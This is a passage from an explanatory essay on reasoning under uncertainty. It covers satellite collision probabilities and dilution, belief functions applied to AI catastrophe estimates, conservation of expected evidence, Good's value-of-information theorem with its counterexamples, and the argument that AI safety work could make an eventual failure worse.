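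Bayesians answer that all these results depend on the prior. The usual collision calculation matches a uniform prior, which treats every relative position in the plane as equally likely before tracking begins. This prior makes large distances more likely than small ones, because the plane has more area far from the centre. If real encounters follow the same pattern, expecting a larger distance isn't a bias. Martin (2023), in *A possibility-theoretic solution to Basu's Bayesian–frequentist via media*, accepts that there is no false confidence when the prior probabilities are real and part of the model.

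The dispute is therefore partly about whether operators have a prior they can trust. The uniform prior is a reasonable approximation for ordinary debris, but it would be a terrible choice for an object that someone had aimed at the satellite. Carpenter and colleagues restricted the prior to the region that operators search for close approaches, and found that this usually changed the answer very little. Within that region, the prior probability of a collision is often about one in a million.

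### A correct probability and a poor alarm

Even with a trustworthy prior, operators have to distinguish the probability of a collision, given the data, from the probability that a warning rule stays silent, given that a collision is coming.

Suppose operators screen 100 million close approaches, 100 of which would end in a collision. They issue a warning whenever the collision probability exceeds 4.4 in 10,000. For the table, suppose also that objects are equally likely to pass anywhere in the region searched, and that the error is the same in every direction.

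| Error, as a multiple of the combined radius | Warnings | Collisions with a warning | Collisions without a warning | Chance of collision if there is no warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 19,000 | 98 | 2 | 1 in 50 million |
| 10 | 49,000 | 91 | 9 | 1 in 11 million |
| 20 | 84,000 | 65 | 35 | 1 in 3 million |
| 40 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 1 in 1 million |

Poorer data don't make a collision less likely, since every row has 100 collisions before any manoeuvres. Poorer data do make the warnings worse, and past a certain point the warnings stop.

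The collision probabilities are still right on average. With an error of 20 times the radius, about 1 in 1,300 of the approaches with a warning would end in a collision, compared with 1 in 3 million of those without one. But an operator who assumed that every approach without a warning was safe would miss 35 of the 100 collisions.

Balch and colleagues therefore show that a fixed threshold doesn't give a fixed level of protection, and that a low probability may reflect a lack of evidence. But they go too far in concluding that the theorem proves the Bayesians wrong. The Bayesian reply shows that a low probability can be the right one to bet on, but not that the warning system works, which an operator can't learn from the collision probability alone.

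Deliberately adding noise to a precise measurement can't make a satellite look safer, because an operator who has seen the original has to keep using it. Overstating the error is a more realistic danger. Carpenter and colleagues report that suppliers of tracking data often want to build in extra caution, but inflating the error lowers the calculated collision probability once the error is larger than the value at which that probability peaks. Strigini and Wright found the same mistake in nuclear guidance.

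### What operators do

The NASA programme that protects the agency's uncrewed satellites typically considers a manoeuvre when the collision probability exceeds 1 in 10,000, according to Hejduk and colleagues. If the probability exceeds this threshold despite poor data, they regard the danger as serious. If it is below the threshold and the error is large enough to cause dilution, they say the data support no conclusion about safety. They still recommend treating this low probability like any other and not manoeuvring the satellite.

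One of their reasons is that manoeuvres have drawbacks. A thruster can stick, and the satellite may stop collecting data until it returns to its normal orbit. Poorer data also require larger manoeuvres, because the satellite has to move further to clear a larger region of possible positions.

Hejduk and colleagues also point out that operators already accept far greater risks from debris they can't see. About 500,000 pieces are at least a centimetre across, large enough to destroy most spacecraft, but the catalogue held only about 22,000 objects. A new radar, the Space Fence, was expected to make the catalogue three to ten times larger by detecting objects already in orbit. They see no reason why discovering these objects should oblige operators to dodge them on ambiguous data. This argument is weaker than the one about costs, because having to accept a large risk doesn't justify ignoring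 a smaller one that operators can reduce, if the burden of reducing it is small enough.

Some operators use the maximum collision probability instead. They keep the estimated miss distance and the shape of the error region fixed, shrink the region until the probability peaks, and compare that peak with their threshold. If the peak is below the threshold, the encounter looks safe at any level of precision. In the example on a line, an error of 100 gives a probability of 0.8% but a maximum of 16%. In one NASA case, the probability was 6.3 in a billion and the maximum was 4.6 in a million. In another, the probability was 6.9 in 10 million, but the maximum was 4.6 in 10,000, high enough to justify considering a manoeuvre.

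The maximum is the probability an analyst would calculate if further tracking confirmed the present miss distance and reduced the error to the size that gives the highest result. It isn't the probability that the objects will collide. New tracking usually changes the miss distance as well as the error.

Hejduk and colleagues tested these rules on about 11,000 close approaches to twelve NASA spacecraft, mostly using data from 2017 and 2018, and focusing on those with dilution. Two days before closest approach, the rule based on ordinary probability would have required 48 manoeuvres, and the one based on maximum probability 95. A rule like the one Balch and colleagues propose, using 95% regions, would have required 364. Depending on the day, that rule required six to ten times as many manoeuvres as the ordinary one.

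Another alternative is a p-value, the probability that tracking errors would produce an estimate at least this far from a collision if the objects were going to collide. In the example on a line, the p-value for a direct hit is 0.3% with an error of 1, 32% with an error of 3, and 92% with an error of 30. It keeps rising because larger errors can more easily make a collision look like a miss. A p-value of 92% means that the data give almost no reason to rule out a collision, not that the chance of one is 92%.

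For small objects with the same error in both directions, the collision probability is approximately the p-value multiplied by the highest collision probability possible with data of that quality. This maximum falls as the error grows, which is why the collision probability suffers from dilution and the p-value doesn't. Most close approaches are harmless because the target is small, but the p-value doesn't take the target's size into account.

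Elkantassi and colleagues compared the collision probability with the p-value on NASA data in *Statistical Inference on the Miss Distance Compared to Collision Probability*, presented at a European conference on space debris in April 2025. They proved that the calculated collision probability can never exceed the p-value. Of some 75,000 encounters, 315 had a collision probability above 1 in 10,000, while 11,576 had a p-value above that threshold. Raising the p-value cutoff to 10% reduced the number of warnings to 5,246, but these missed 79 of the 315 encounters. None of the encounters ended in a collision, so the comparison shows how often the two rules disagree but not which is better.

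To find out, Carpenter and colleagues created an artificial collision and a miss from each of 19,317 real encounters. When the misses were far from the collisions, both measures worked well. When the misses were close to the collisions, the p-value caught more collisions for the same number of false alarms. But half of the encounters in this test were collisions, however poor the data, which favours a measure that ignores how rare collisions are. Carpenter and colleagues expect the p-value to produce more false alarms in practice, and call for a study of whether operators could keep them to an acceptable level.

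### Leaving some belief unassigned

The regions that Balch and colleagues propose are a simple use of belief functions, which come from the same theory of evidence as Lohn's example of a die with three hidden faces. A belief function measures how strongly the evidence supports a claim. Support for a claim and support for its opposite can add up to less than 100%, with the rest left unassigned. The plausibility of a claim is 100% minus the support for its opposite.

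In the example on a line, an error of 0.5 gives a 95% confidence interval from about 2 to 4. The interval is entirely outside the collision zone, so belief in a miss is 95% and the plausibility of a collision is 5%. With an error of 30, the interval runs from about −56 to 62 and includes both collisions and misses. Belief is then zero for both outcomes, and both are 100% plausible. The measurements hardly favour either outcome, so these values describe them better than a 97.4% probability of a miss does.

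To prevent false confidence, Balch and colleagues require that a false claim receive a belief of 99% or more at most 1% of the time, with matching limits at every other level of belief. Confidence regions meet this condition. Cunen, Hjort and Schweder (2026) argue in *Confidence in confidence distributions!* that summarising confidence intervals at every confidence level also avoids the problem.

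In a May 2026 brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Lohn proposed using belief functions for AI risk. Policymakers would still ask experts for the probability of a catastrophe, but they would also ask how strong the evidence is that it will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't. They would treat any weight not assigned to either side as ignorance.

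The answers could help show what people disagree about. In one study, sceptics put the probability of an AI catastrophe at 0.1%, and concerned experts put it at 25%. Lohn shows that both groups might be equally certain, at 0.05%, that a catastrophe will happen. If the sceptics were 49.95% certain that it won't and the concerned experts only 0.15% certain, dividing each group's certainty of catastrophe by its total certainty would give the 0.1% and the 25%. The groups would then disagree about the evidence *against* catastrophe. This is only a possibility, because nobody had asked them these questions.

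The proposal becomes harder to use when analysts combine several opinions. Lohn considers two experts who are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe. The combined result depends on what the remaining 85% and 80% mean and on how the analyst handles contradictions between the experts. Dempster's rule discards the contradiction and rescales the rest, while Yager's rule counts it as ignorance.

| What the remainder means | Rule | Belief in catastrophe | Plausibility of catastrophe |
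|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Either | 32% | 100% |
| Certainty that there will be no catastrophe | Dempster's | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| Certainty that there will be no catastrophe | Yager's | 3% | 32% |
| Certainty of no catastrophe, but each expert is only 30% reliable | Dempster's | 7.8% | 58% |

Suppose a policy is worth adopting if the probability of catastrophe is above 10%. If belief and plausibility are limits on the probability, the policy is worth adopting based on the row with 32% and 100%, but not based on the row with 4.2%. The other two rows don't settle the question. Lohn warns that belief and plausibility aren't always limits on the probability, which makes them even harder to act on. Lohn also admits that the choice of rule can produce strange and varied results, and presents the method mainly as a way to think and communicate about risk.

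Satellite operators face the same difficulty, because they can't tell from a belief of zero and a plausibility of 100% whether a collision is likely enough to justify a manoeuvre. Acting whenever a collision is plausible leads to hundreds of extra manoeuvres, but operators who waited for a positive belief in a collision would almost never move their satellites.

Operators could get much of the benefit of belief functions by reporting a p-value next to the collision probability. In the example on a line, a probability of 0.8% can come from an error of 0.83 or an error of 100, and justifies the same bet either way. But the p-value for a direct hit is 0.03% with the smaller error and 98% with the larger one. An operator who sees both numbers can tell whether there is evidence against a collision or hardly any evidence at all.

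## Does research on existential risk raise or lower the risk?

Bates urged funders to spend far more on finding out whether we live in a high-risk or a low-risk world. The essay's own figures make this advice look alarming, because if doubt about the steps lowered the estimate from 18.7% to 1.6%, research that removes the doubt should raise it again. A funder who wants a low risk might then decide that it's safer not to fund the research.

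That conclusion is mistaken because research can raise the estimate of a danger without raising the danger itself. An astronomer who spots an asteroid heading for the Earth raises everyone's estimate of an impact, but the asteroid was already on its way. The danger changes only if somebody acts on the discovery or the search affects the world in some other way. The conclusion is also wrong about the estimate, because someone whose estimate is a real probability shouldn't expect research to raise it on average.

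### What to expect from one's next estimate

Suppose a research project will produce exactly one of several findings, E₁, E₂ and so on, and write C for the catastrophe. After finding Eₖ, an analyst who updates correctly will have the probability P(C | Eₖ). Before the project starts, she can weight each of these later probabilities by how likely she thinks the finding is:

Σ P(Eₖ) × P(C | Eₖ) = Σ P(C and Eₖ) = P(C)

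The first step follows from the definition of a conditional probability. The second works because exactly one finding will turn up, so the sum counts every way the catastrophe could happen exactly once. Her probability now is therefore the average of her possible later probabilities. This rule is usually called conservation of expected evidence. If she expected her probability to rise on average, she would already have a reason to raise it.

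In the two-step catastrophe, if the analyst learned whether each step has a probability of 10% or 90%, she would put the risk at 81%, 9%, 9% or 1%. These average 25%, the probability she started with. If she learned about the first step alone, she would put the risk at 45% or 5%, which also average 25%.

A second analyst holds the same opinion but reports the geometric mean of odds, which is 12.5%. Her figure behaves differently.

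| Figure reported | Before research | Average after learning the first step | Average after learning both steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of catastrophe | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 12.5% | 21.2% | 25% |

She should expect research to double her figure of 12.5%, although it can't reveal any danger she hadn't already allowed for. This shows that her figure was never her probability. Suppose she sells a ticket for 12.5 cents that pays a dollar if the catastrophe happens, and promises to buy it back at her new figure once the research is finished. She will pay 81, 9, 9 or 1 cents, an average of 25 cents, so by her own credences she expects to lose 12.5 cents.

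Her losses on the ticket still average 12.5 cents, although she could correctly reply that her figure is stable in one sense, because the geometric mean of her possible later odds equals her present odds.

The same reasoning applies to the survey of AI risk. If perfect research would reveal which of the 5,000 simulated worlds is ours, someone who reported 1.6% should expect the figure to rise to 9.65% on average, while someone who started at 9.65% should expect no change on average. Research seemed to raise the risk because the starting figure of 1.6% wasn't a probability of catastrophe.

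### Why most worries fade

The rule requires the later estimates to average out to the current one, but they can still fall much more often than they rise. The first analyst's estimate of 25% has a one-in-four chance of rising by 56 percentage points, to 81%, and a three-in-four chance of falling, by about 19 points on average.

In *Rational predictions often update predictably*, Lewis (2023) uses this kind of imbalance to defend forecasters whose estimates move gradually in one direction for weeks. The imbalance is most obvious when a question has a deadline. Suppose a volcano has a 10% chance of erupting within ten weeks, and the chance per week stays the same until it does. After one quiet week, the probability of an eruption before the deadline is 9.05%. The forecaster had about a 99% chance of making that small reduction and about a 1% chance of seeing an eruption and jumping to 100%,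 so the expected estimate was still 10%.

Forecasts can also drift without a deadline. In January 2022, forecasters on Metaculus gave Emmanuel Macron about a 60% chance of re-election as president of France. Anyone who agreed should have expected the next piece of news to favour him, since news tends to favour the eventual winner. Lewis suggests that good news might raise the forecast to 63% and bad news might lower it to 54%. The average forecast is still 60% if good news is twice as likely as bad. Good news is still a reason to raise the forecast, unless the forecaster was already certain it would come.

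Some critics see a steady drift in forecasts as proof that forecasters are updating too slowly. Checking this requires a long record of similar questions, to see whether events with a forecast of 80% happen about 80% of the time.

Garfinkel, in *We should expect to worry more about speculative risks*, applies the same idea to threats to humanity. Someone who first hears about one of the more plausible threats might reasonably think there is a 10% chance that it is a major risk, meaning one with a high actual chance of causing an existential catastrophe. Understanding the threat clearly would then have about a 90% chance of making that person less worried. For example, many serious people in the 1960s and 1970s feared that overpopulation would soon cause a collapse. Garfinkel thinks a newcomer could have reasonably given that fear a 10% chance of being right, even though it turned out to be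 wrong.

Some threats are easier to analyse than others. Researchers studying climate change can use tested models and records of past temperatures, while those studying misaligned AI have had to rely much more on abstract arguments and loose analogies. Worry about the threats that are easier to analyse will usually fade as evidence comes in, while worry about the others stays near where it began. The threats that are hardest to analyse will therefore tend to rank as the most worrying, even if no one has made a mistake.

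Garfinkel illustrates this with two slot machines. Each has a 10% chance of being the kind that always pays and a 90% chance of being the kind that never does, and the player can't see the payouts. The first machine has a model number, so the player can call the manufacturer. The second has no markings. The player will most likely learn that the first machine never pays, and should then prefer the second, which still has a 10% chance of being the kind that always pays. The player should not lower that estimate just because a call about the second machine would probably have brought bad news too.

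One reader objected that if there were many threats, at least one would probably be both serious and easy to study, and people would worry about that one. Garfinkel agreed that the explanation works only for a short list, and suggested a list of six: nuclear war, misaligned AI, pandemics, nanotechnology, climate change and overpopulation. If researchers can fully understand five of these, and each independently has a 10% chance of being a major risk, there is a 59% chance that none of the five is. The sixth, which is still poorly understood, would then seem the most worrying. With 20 well-understood threats instead of five, the chance that none is a major risk would be only 12%.

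Another reader thought 10% was too high to begin with. By this reader's estimate, about 99% of the things that first seem like a possible threat to human survival later look no more than 1% likely to be one. Even if the rest were certain to kill everyone, the starting probability should be at most

0.99 × 1% + 0.01 × 100% = 2%

Garfinkel replied that he meant the 10% only for the most plausible threats, and that the starting probability for a fear such as the collapse of honeybees should be below 1%. Whether further evidence typically makes someone more or less worried depends on this starting probability. Someone who is already 90% confident that AI is a major risk should expect further evidence to make them *more* worried nine times out of ten. Garfinkel's argument is for people who find the case for AI risk suggestive but far from clear.

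This differs from the optimizer's curse, which makes the top estimate on a list too high on average. The 10% in Garfinkel's example is right on average, so it would be a mistake to lower it because it will probably fall.

That error can be hard to notice, because whoever makes it usually seems to have been right. Lewis describes an overconfident forecaster who says 99% on ten questions that each deserve 90%. The same can happen with dangers. Suppose ten fears each deserve a credence of 10%, and a sceptic gives each of them 1%. Nine turn out to be groundless, and each time opinion moves towards the sceptic. But the tenth is real, and the sceptic's Brier score for all ten is 0.098, worse than the 0.090 of someone who said 10% every time.

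### Finding out who wired the house

Research can change the danger itself if people act on what they learn. In Bates's example of the house with doubtful wiring, suppose the owner has a 10% credence that Smith did the work. If he did, the chance of a fire this year is 50%, and if he didn't, it is 1%. Her probability of a fire is

0.10 × 50% + 0.90 × 1% = 5.9%

She can buy a precaution that removes 90% of the risk of a fire. To compare its price with that risk, she asks how much extra risk she would accept to avoid paying.

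Suppose she will buy the precaution only if it removes at least 6 percentage points of risk. Without knowing who did the wiring, she expects it to remove 5.31 points, so she doesn't buy it. If she first finds out who did the wiring, she will buy it only if it was Smith. His wiring would then have a 5% chance of causing a fire instead of 50%, so her overall chance of a fire falls to 0.10 × 5% + 0.90 × 1%, or 1.4%.

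Now suppose the precaution costs 5 points. If she doesn't know who did the wiring, she buys it, and her chance of a fire is 0.59%. If she finds out first, she again buys it only if Smith did the wiring, and her chance of a fire is 1.4%, more than twice as high.

| Cost of the precaution | Does she learn first? | Chance of fire | Expected cost of the precaution | Total expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
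| 6 points | No | 5.9% | 0 | 5.9 points |
| 6 points | Yes | 1.4% | 0.6 points | 2.0 points |
| 5 points | No | 0.59% | 5 points | 5.59 points |
| 5 points | Yes | 1.4% | 0.5 points | 1.9 points |

She is better off learning first in both cases. When the precaution means losing 5 points, she accepts a slightly higher chance of a fire in return for a nine-in-ten chance of keeping those points, which is worthwhile by her own values.

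The effect of research on the danger depends on what people would have done without it. If they were taking no precautions because a 5.9% risk didn't seem to justify the expense, learning more can only lead them to add precautions, which would make them safer. If they were already paying for protection, learning more may show them that they probably don't need it, and the danger may rise when they stop paying for it.

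### Can free information ever hurt?

The value of information is how much better one expects to do by learning something before acting. In the house example, it is 3.9 points when taking the precaution loses 6 points, and about 3.7 when it loses 5. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that, under certain assumptions, the value of free information is never negative.

Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, describes the puzzle Good was answering. The philosopher A. J. Ayer imagined a gambler who could judge a racehorse's chances either from knowing that a champion jockey would ride it, or from that fact and many others. Each probability is correct given its evidence, so the puzzle is why the gambler should bet on the one that uses more. The philosopher Frank Ramsey had already found a proof like Good's but left it unpublished, and the logician Janina Hosiasson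 published a closely related argument in 1931.

The proof is short. Let *U*(*j*, Eₖ) be the value the owner expects from option *j* if the finding is Eₖ. Then

max over *j* of Σ P(Eₖ) × *U*(*j*, Eₖ) ≤ Σ P(Eₖ) × max over *j* of *U*(*j*, Eₖ)

On the left, she chooses before learning the finding, so she takes the option that is best on average, while on the right she waits and takes the option that is best given the finding. She can't expect to do worse by waiting, because she could always ignore the finding. *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (2026) proves a general version of this result and interprets it as a rational agent's trust in a better-informed version of itself.

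Torsell adds that the two sides are equal only if learning doesn't change which options are best. If the precaution cost less than 0.9 points, the owner would buy it whoever did the wiring. If it cost more than 45, she wouldn't buy it even if Smith had done it. Between these prices, finding out who did the wiring can change her decision, so it has some value.

Good's theorem assumes that the information is free, that the owner interprets it correctly and acts on it, and that looking doesn't change how good her options are. Research usually costs something, and the owner shouldn't pay a detective more than the information is worth. Schwarz's *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* gives an example in which looking does change the options. A reader choosing between a crime novel and a biography prefers the novel for its suspense, so has good reason not to read a summary that reveals the villain.

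In another of Schwarz's examples, a psychologist has predicted which of two boxes a person would choose with no information, and has put a dollar in that one. Someone offers the person a free note that is 90% likely to name the right box. Without the note, the person gets the dollar. After reading it, the person would choose whichever box it names, and so could expect only 90 cents. The note lowers the expected winnings because the psychologist placed the dollar according to what the person would choose without it.

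*Can free evidence be bad?* (Bradley and Steele, 2016) shows that the theorem also fails for some people who express uncertainty as a range of probabilities. Suppose a fair coin has landed out of sight, and a sealed box holds a card that is red or black. The probability that the card is red could be anything from 0 to 100%. An observer will truthfully report whether the coin and card match, where heads matches red and tails matches black. The probability of heads then becomes the unknown probability of red if they match, or of black if they don't. Either report therefore changes the probability of heads from exactly 50% to a range from 0 to 100%.

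A cautious person who judges every bet by the lowest probability in the range would pay 40 cents for a dollar ticket on heads before the report but nothing after it, so she should prefer not to hear it. Grünwald and Halpern's *When Ignorance Is Bliss* calls this widening of the range dilation, and argues that ignoring information can be sensible for people who reason with sets of probabilities. Someone who gives red a single credence of 50% doesn't have this problem, because her probability of heads stays at 50% after either report.

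### When other people use the findings

Good's theorem concerns one person learning something and then making a choice. Research on catastrophes reaches companies, governments and sometimes terrorists, who may all react to it. London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, credit the economist Jack Hirshleifer with showing in 1971 that other people's reactions can make information harmful.

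Suppose a landlord owns the house and bears a tenth of the harm from a fire, while his tenants bear the rest. The precaution now costs only 0.5 points. If the landlord doesn't know who did the wiring, the precaution saves him a tenth of 5.31 points, or 0.53, so he buys it. If he learns that Smith didn't do the wiring, it saves him only 0.09 points, so he doesn't. Finding out first raises the chance of a fire from 0.59% to 1.4%, and the total loss to landlord and tenants from 1.09 points to 1.45. The information was free and true, and the landlord used it rationally, but the tenants lost more than he gained. A company is in the same position when it pays for safety measures and the public bears most of the risk.

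Findings can also help people do harm directly. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term *information hazard* for the danger that true information will cause harm or enable someone to cause it. A study of which mutations make a virus more contagious could help vaccine makers prepare, but it could also help someone create the more contagious version. In such cases it may be worth doing the research but publishing only part of it. Sometimes the work is dangerous even if nobody publishes it, as when researchers have to create the more contagious virus to study it.

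This kind of harm changes the starting probability without breaking the conservation rule. Suppose an analyst puts the risk of a pandemic at 25% if a project doesn't go ahead, and thinks the project would add 2 percentage points. If it goes ahead, her probability is 27% before she learns anything from its results. Her later estimates should still average 27%.

One can then compare the harm with the value of the information. Suppose the owner of the house has to open up the walls to learn who did the wiring, and doing so has a 1% chance of starting a fire. If taking the precaution means a loss of 6 points, this risk raises her expected loss from 2 points to about 3, still much less than the 5.9 she faces without looking.

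Knowledge can also ease a conflict. London and Mohseni study what happens when people clarify their own values instead of learning facts about the world. An arborist and a baker both claim a rare wild orange. As long as they think only about how to divide it, one's gain is the other's loss. Then the arborist realises that she mainly wants the seeds, and the baker that he wants the rind, so both can have what they want. London and Mohseni prove that, under certain assumptions, this kind of reflection can be expected to turn a two-person contest into one where both can gain.

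### False reassurance

Research can also raise the risk by making people feel safer than they are. Suppose the precaution for the house costs 1 point, so the owner would buy it without an inspection. An inspector offers to check the wiring, but he misses Smith's work three times in ten. If he reports no problem, the chance of a fire is still about 2.6%, high enough to justify the precaution. An owner who understands this buys the precaution whatever the inspector reports, but one who treats a clean report as proof skips it after getting one, and her overall chance of a fire rises from 0.59% to 2.75%.

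An essay in Scientific American makes a similar complaint about attempts to create "safer AI", from executive orders to industry standards. It argues that if every solution has gaps, these efforts enable irresponsible development by encouraging the belief that someone will find the answers in time. Jan Leike, who led AI safety work at OpenAI at the time, replied that nothing in the real world is perfect, and that solutions are either good enough or not. His reply is fair, but someone has to decide what counts as good enough, and a developer who wants to release a system has an interest in setting that standard low.

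Research may also reduce the risk of one kind of catastrophe while increasing the risk of another. In a 2021 forum discussion, *Why does (any particular) AI safety work reduce s-risks*, one participant worried that safer AI might be more interested in creating sentient beings, which would increase the risk of suffering on an astronomical scale. Another participant doubted this but said they had no watertight argument against it. A claim that research makes the future safer should therefore specify which danger the research reduces.

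### Could safety work make the eventual failure worse?

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, go further and argue that work on AI safety may be harmful even if it succeeds at first. They compare AI to a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet above the ground, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk would let her climb higher before she falls, so it would be kinder to refuse and let her break a few bones now.

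Their argument about AI has four premises:

- A failure is certain, where a failure means an event that directly kills at least 10,000 people.
- The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse we should expect the outcome to be.
- Safety measures raise the level of power we should expect AI to have at its first failure.
- We should not do what we expect to make things worse.

Cappelen and his co-authors don't apply this argument to safety in general. Sterilising surgical instruments, for example, doesn't make them more powerful. The argument also stops working once a failure could cause the worst possible outcome. If one failure could already kill everyone, a later one might be no worse, though they think AI could do things worse than killing us.

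An optimist might reject the first premise, because safety could improve faster than danger grows. If the chance of failure is 1% this year and halves every year after that, the total chance of failure stays below 2%, even though no year is perfectly safe. If the chance stayed at 1% a year, failure would eventually be almost certain. Cappelen and his co-authors doubt that safety can keep improving like this, because it depends on fallible people and devices, and because preventing every accident takes precision that causing damage doesn't. Even if safety usually stays ahead, a single lapse could be disastrous. They are right that steady improvement would be hard to maintain, but this shows only that failure is likely, not that it is certain.

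A falling chance of failure may not lower the expected damage. If the possible damage doubles each year while the chance of failure halves, the expected damage per year stays about the same. Optimists therefore have to show that the chance of failure falls faster than the possible damage grows, at least until the damage reaches its limit.

Another reply is to reduce the damage from a failure instead of delaying the failure, like putting a net under the climber. According to the paper, some measures do both, such as handles on the rock face that make a fall less likely and give climbers something to grab if they slip, but limiting damage may also make the timing of failures more variable. If damage grows with the square of time, a failure in year 10 does 100 units of harm, while one equally likely to come in year 5 or year 15 does 125 on average. Uncertainty about warming increases the expected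 harm for the same reason.

The most important reply is that preventing the first failure can save lives even if larger failures follow. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne discuss a terrorist who plans to attack a village of 2,000 people, a town of 30,000 and a city of 400,000. If nothing can stop the last two attacks, protecting the village makes the first successful attack larger but still saves 2,000 lives. They agree that one should protect the village, but answer that with AI, a small early disaster might prompt people to prevent a larger one. They add that if AI seems safe, it may attract more funding and reach a dangerous level sooner.

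The dispute then depends on how much people would learn from an early disaster. Suppose a small failure does 1 unit of harm, and a later one, which has a 50% chance of happening, does 100. If the small failure would prompt reforms that cut this chance to 40%, the expected harm without safety work is 1 + 40, or 41 units. Safety work that prevents only the small failure raises the expected harm to 50 units, but safety work that also brings the chance of the later failure below 41% reduces it. If people would learn nothing from the small failure, even preventing that failure alone lowers the expected harm, from 51 units to 50.

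These numbers are invented, but they show which kinds of research the argument counts against most. A technique that fixes today's visible faults, and so persuades a company to build a much more powerful system, works like the chalk. Research that reveals the height of the cliff may persuade the climber to come down. The paper's policy suggestions are consistent with this distinction, since they include restricting some kinds of AI research and computer hardware, and moving effort away from certain kinds of safety work.
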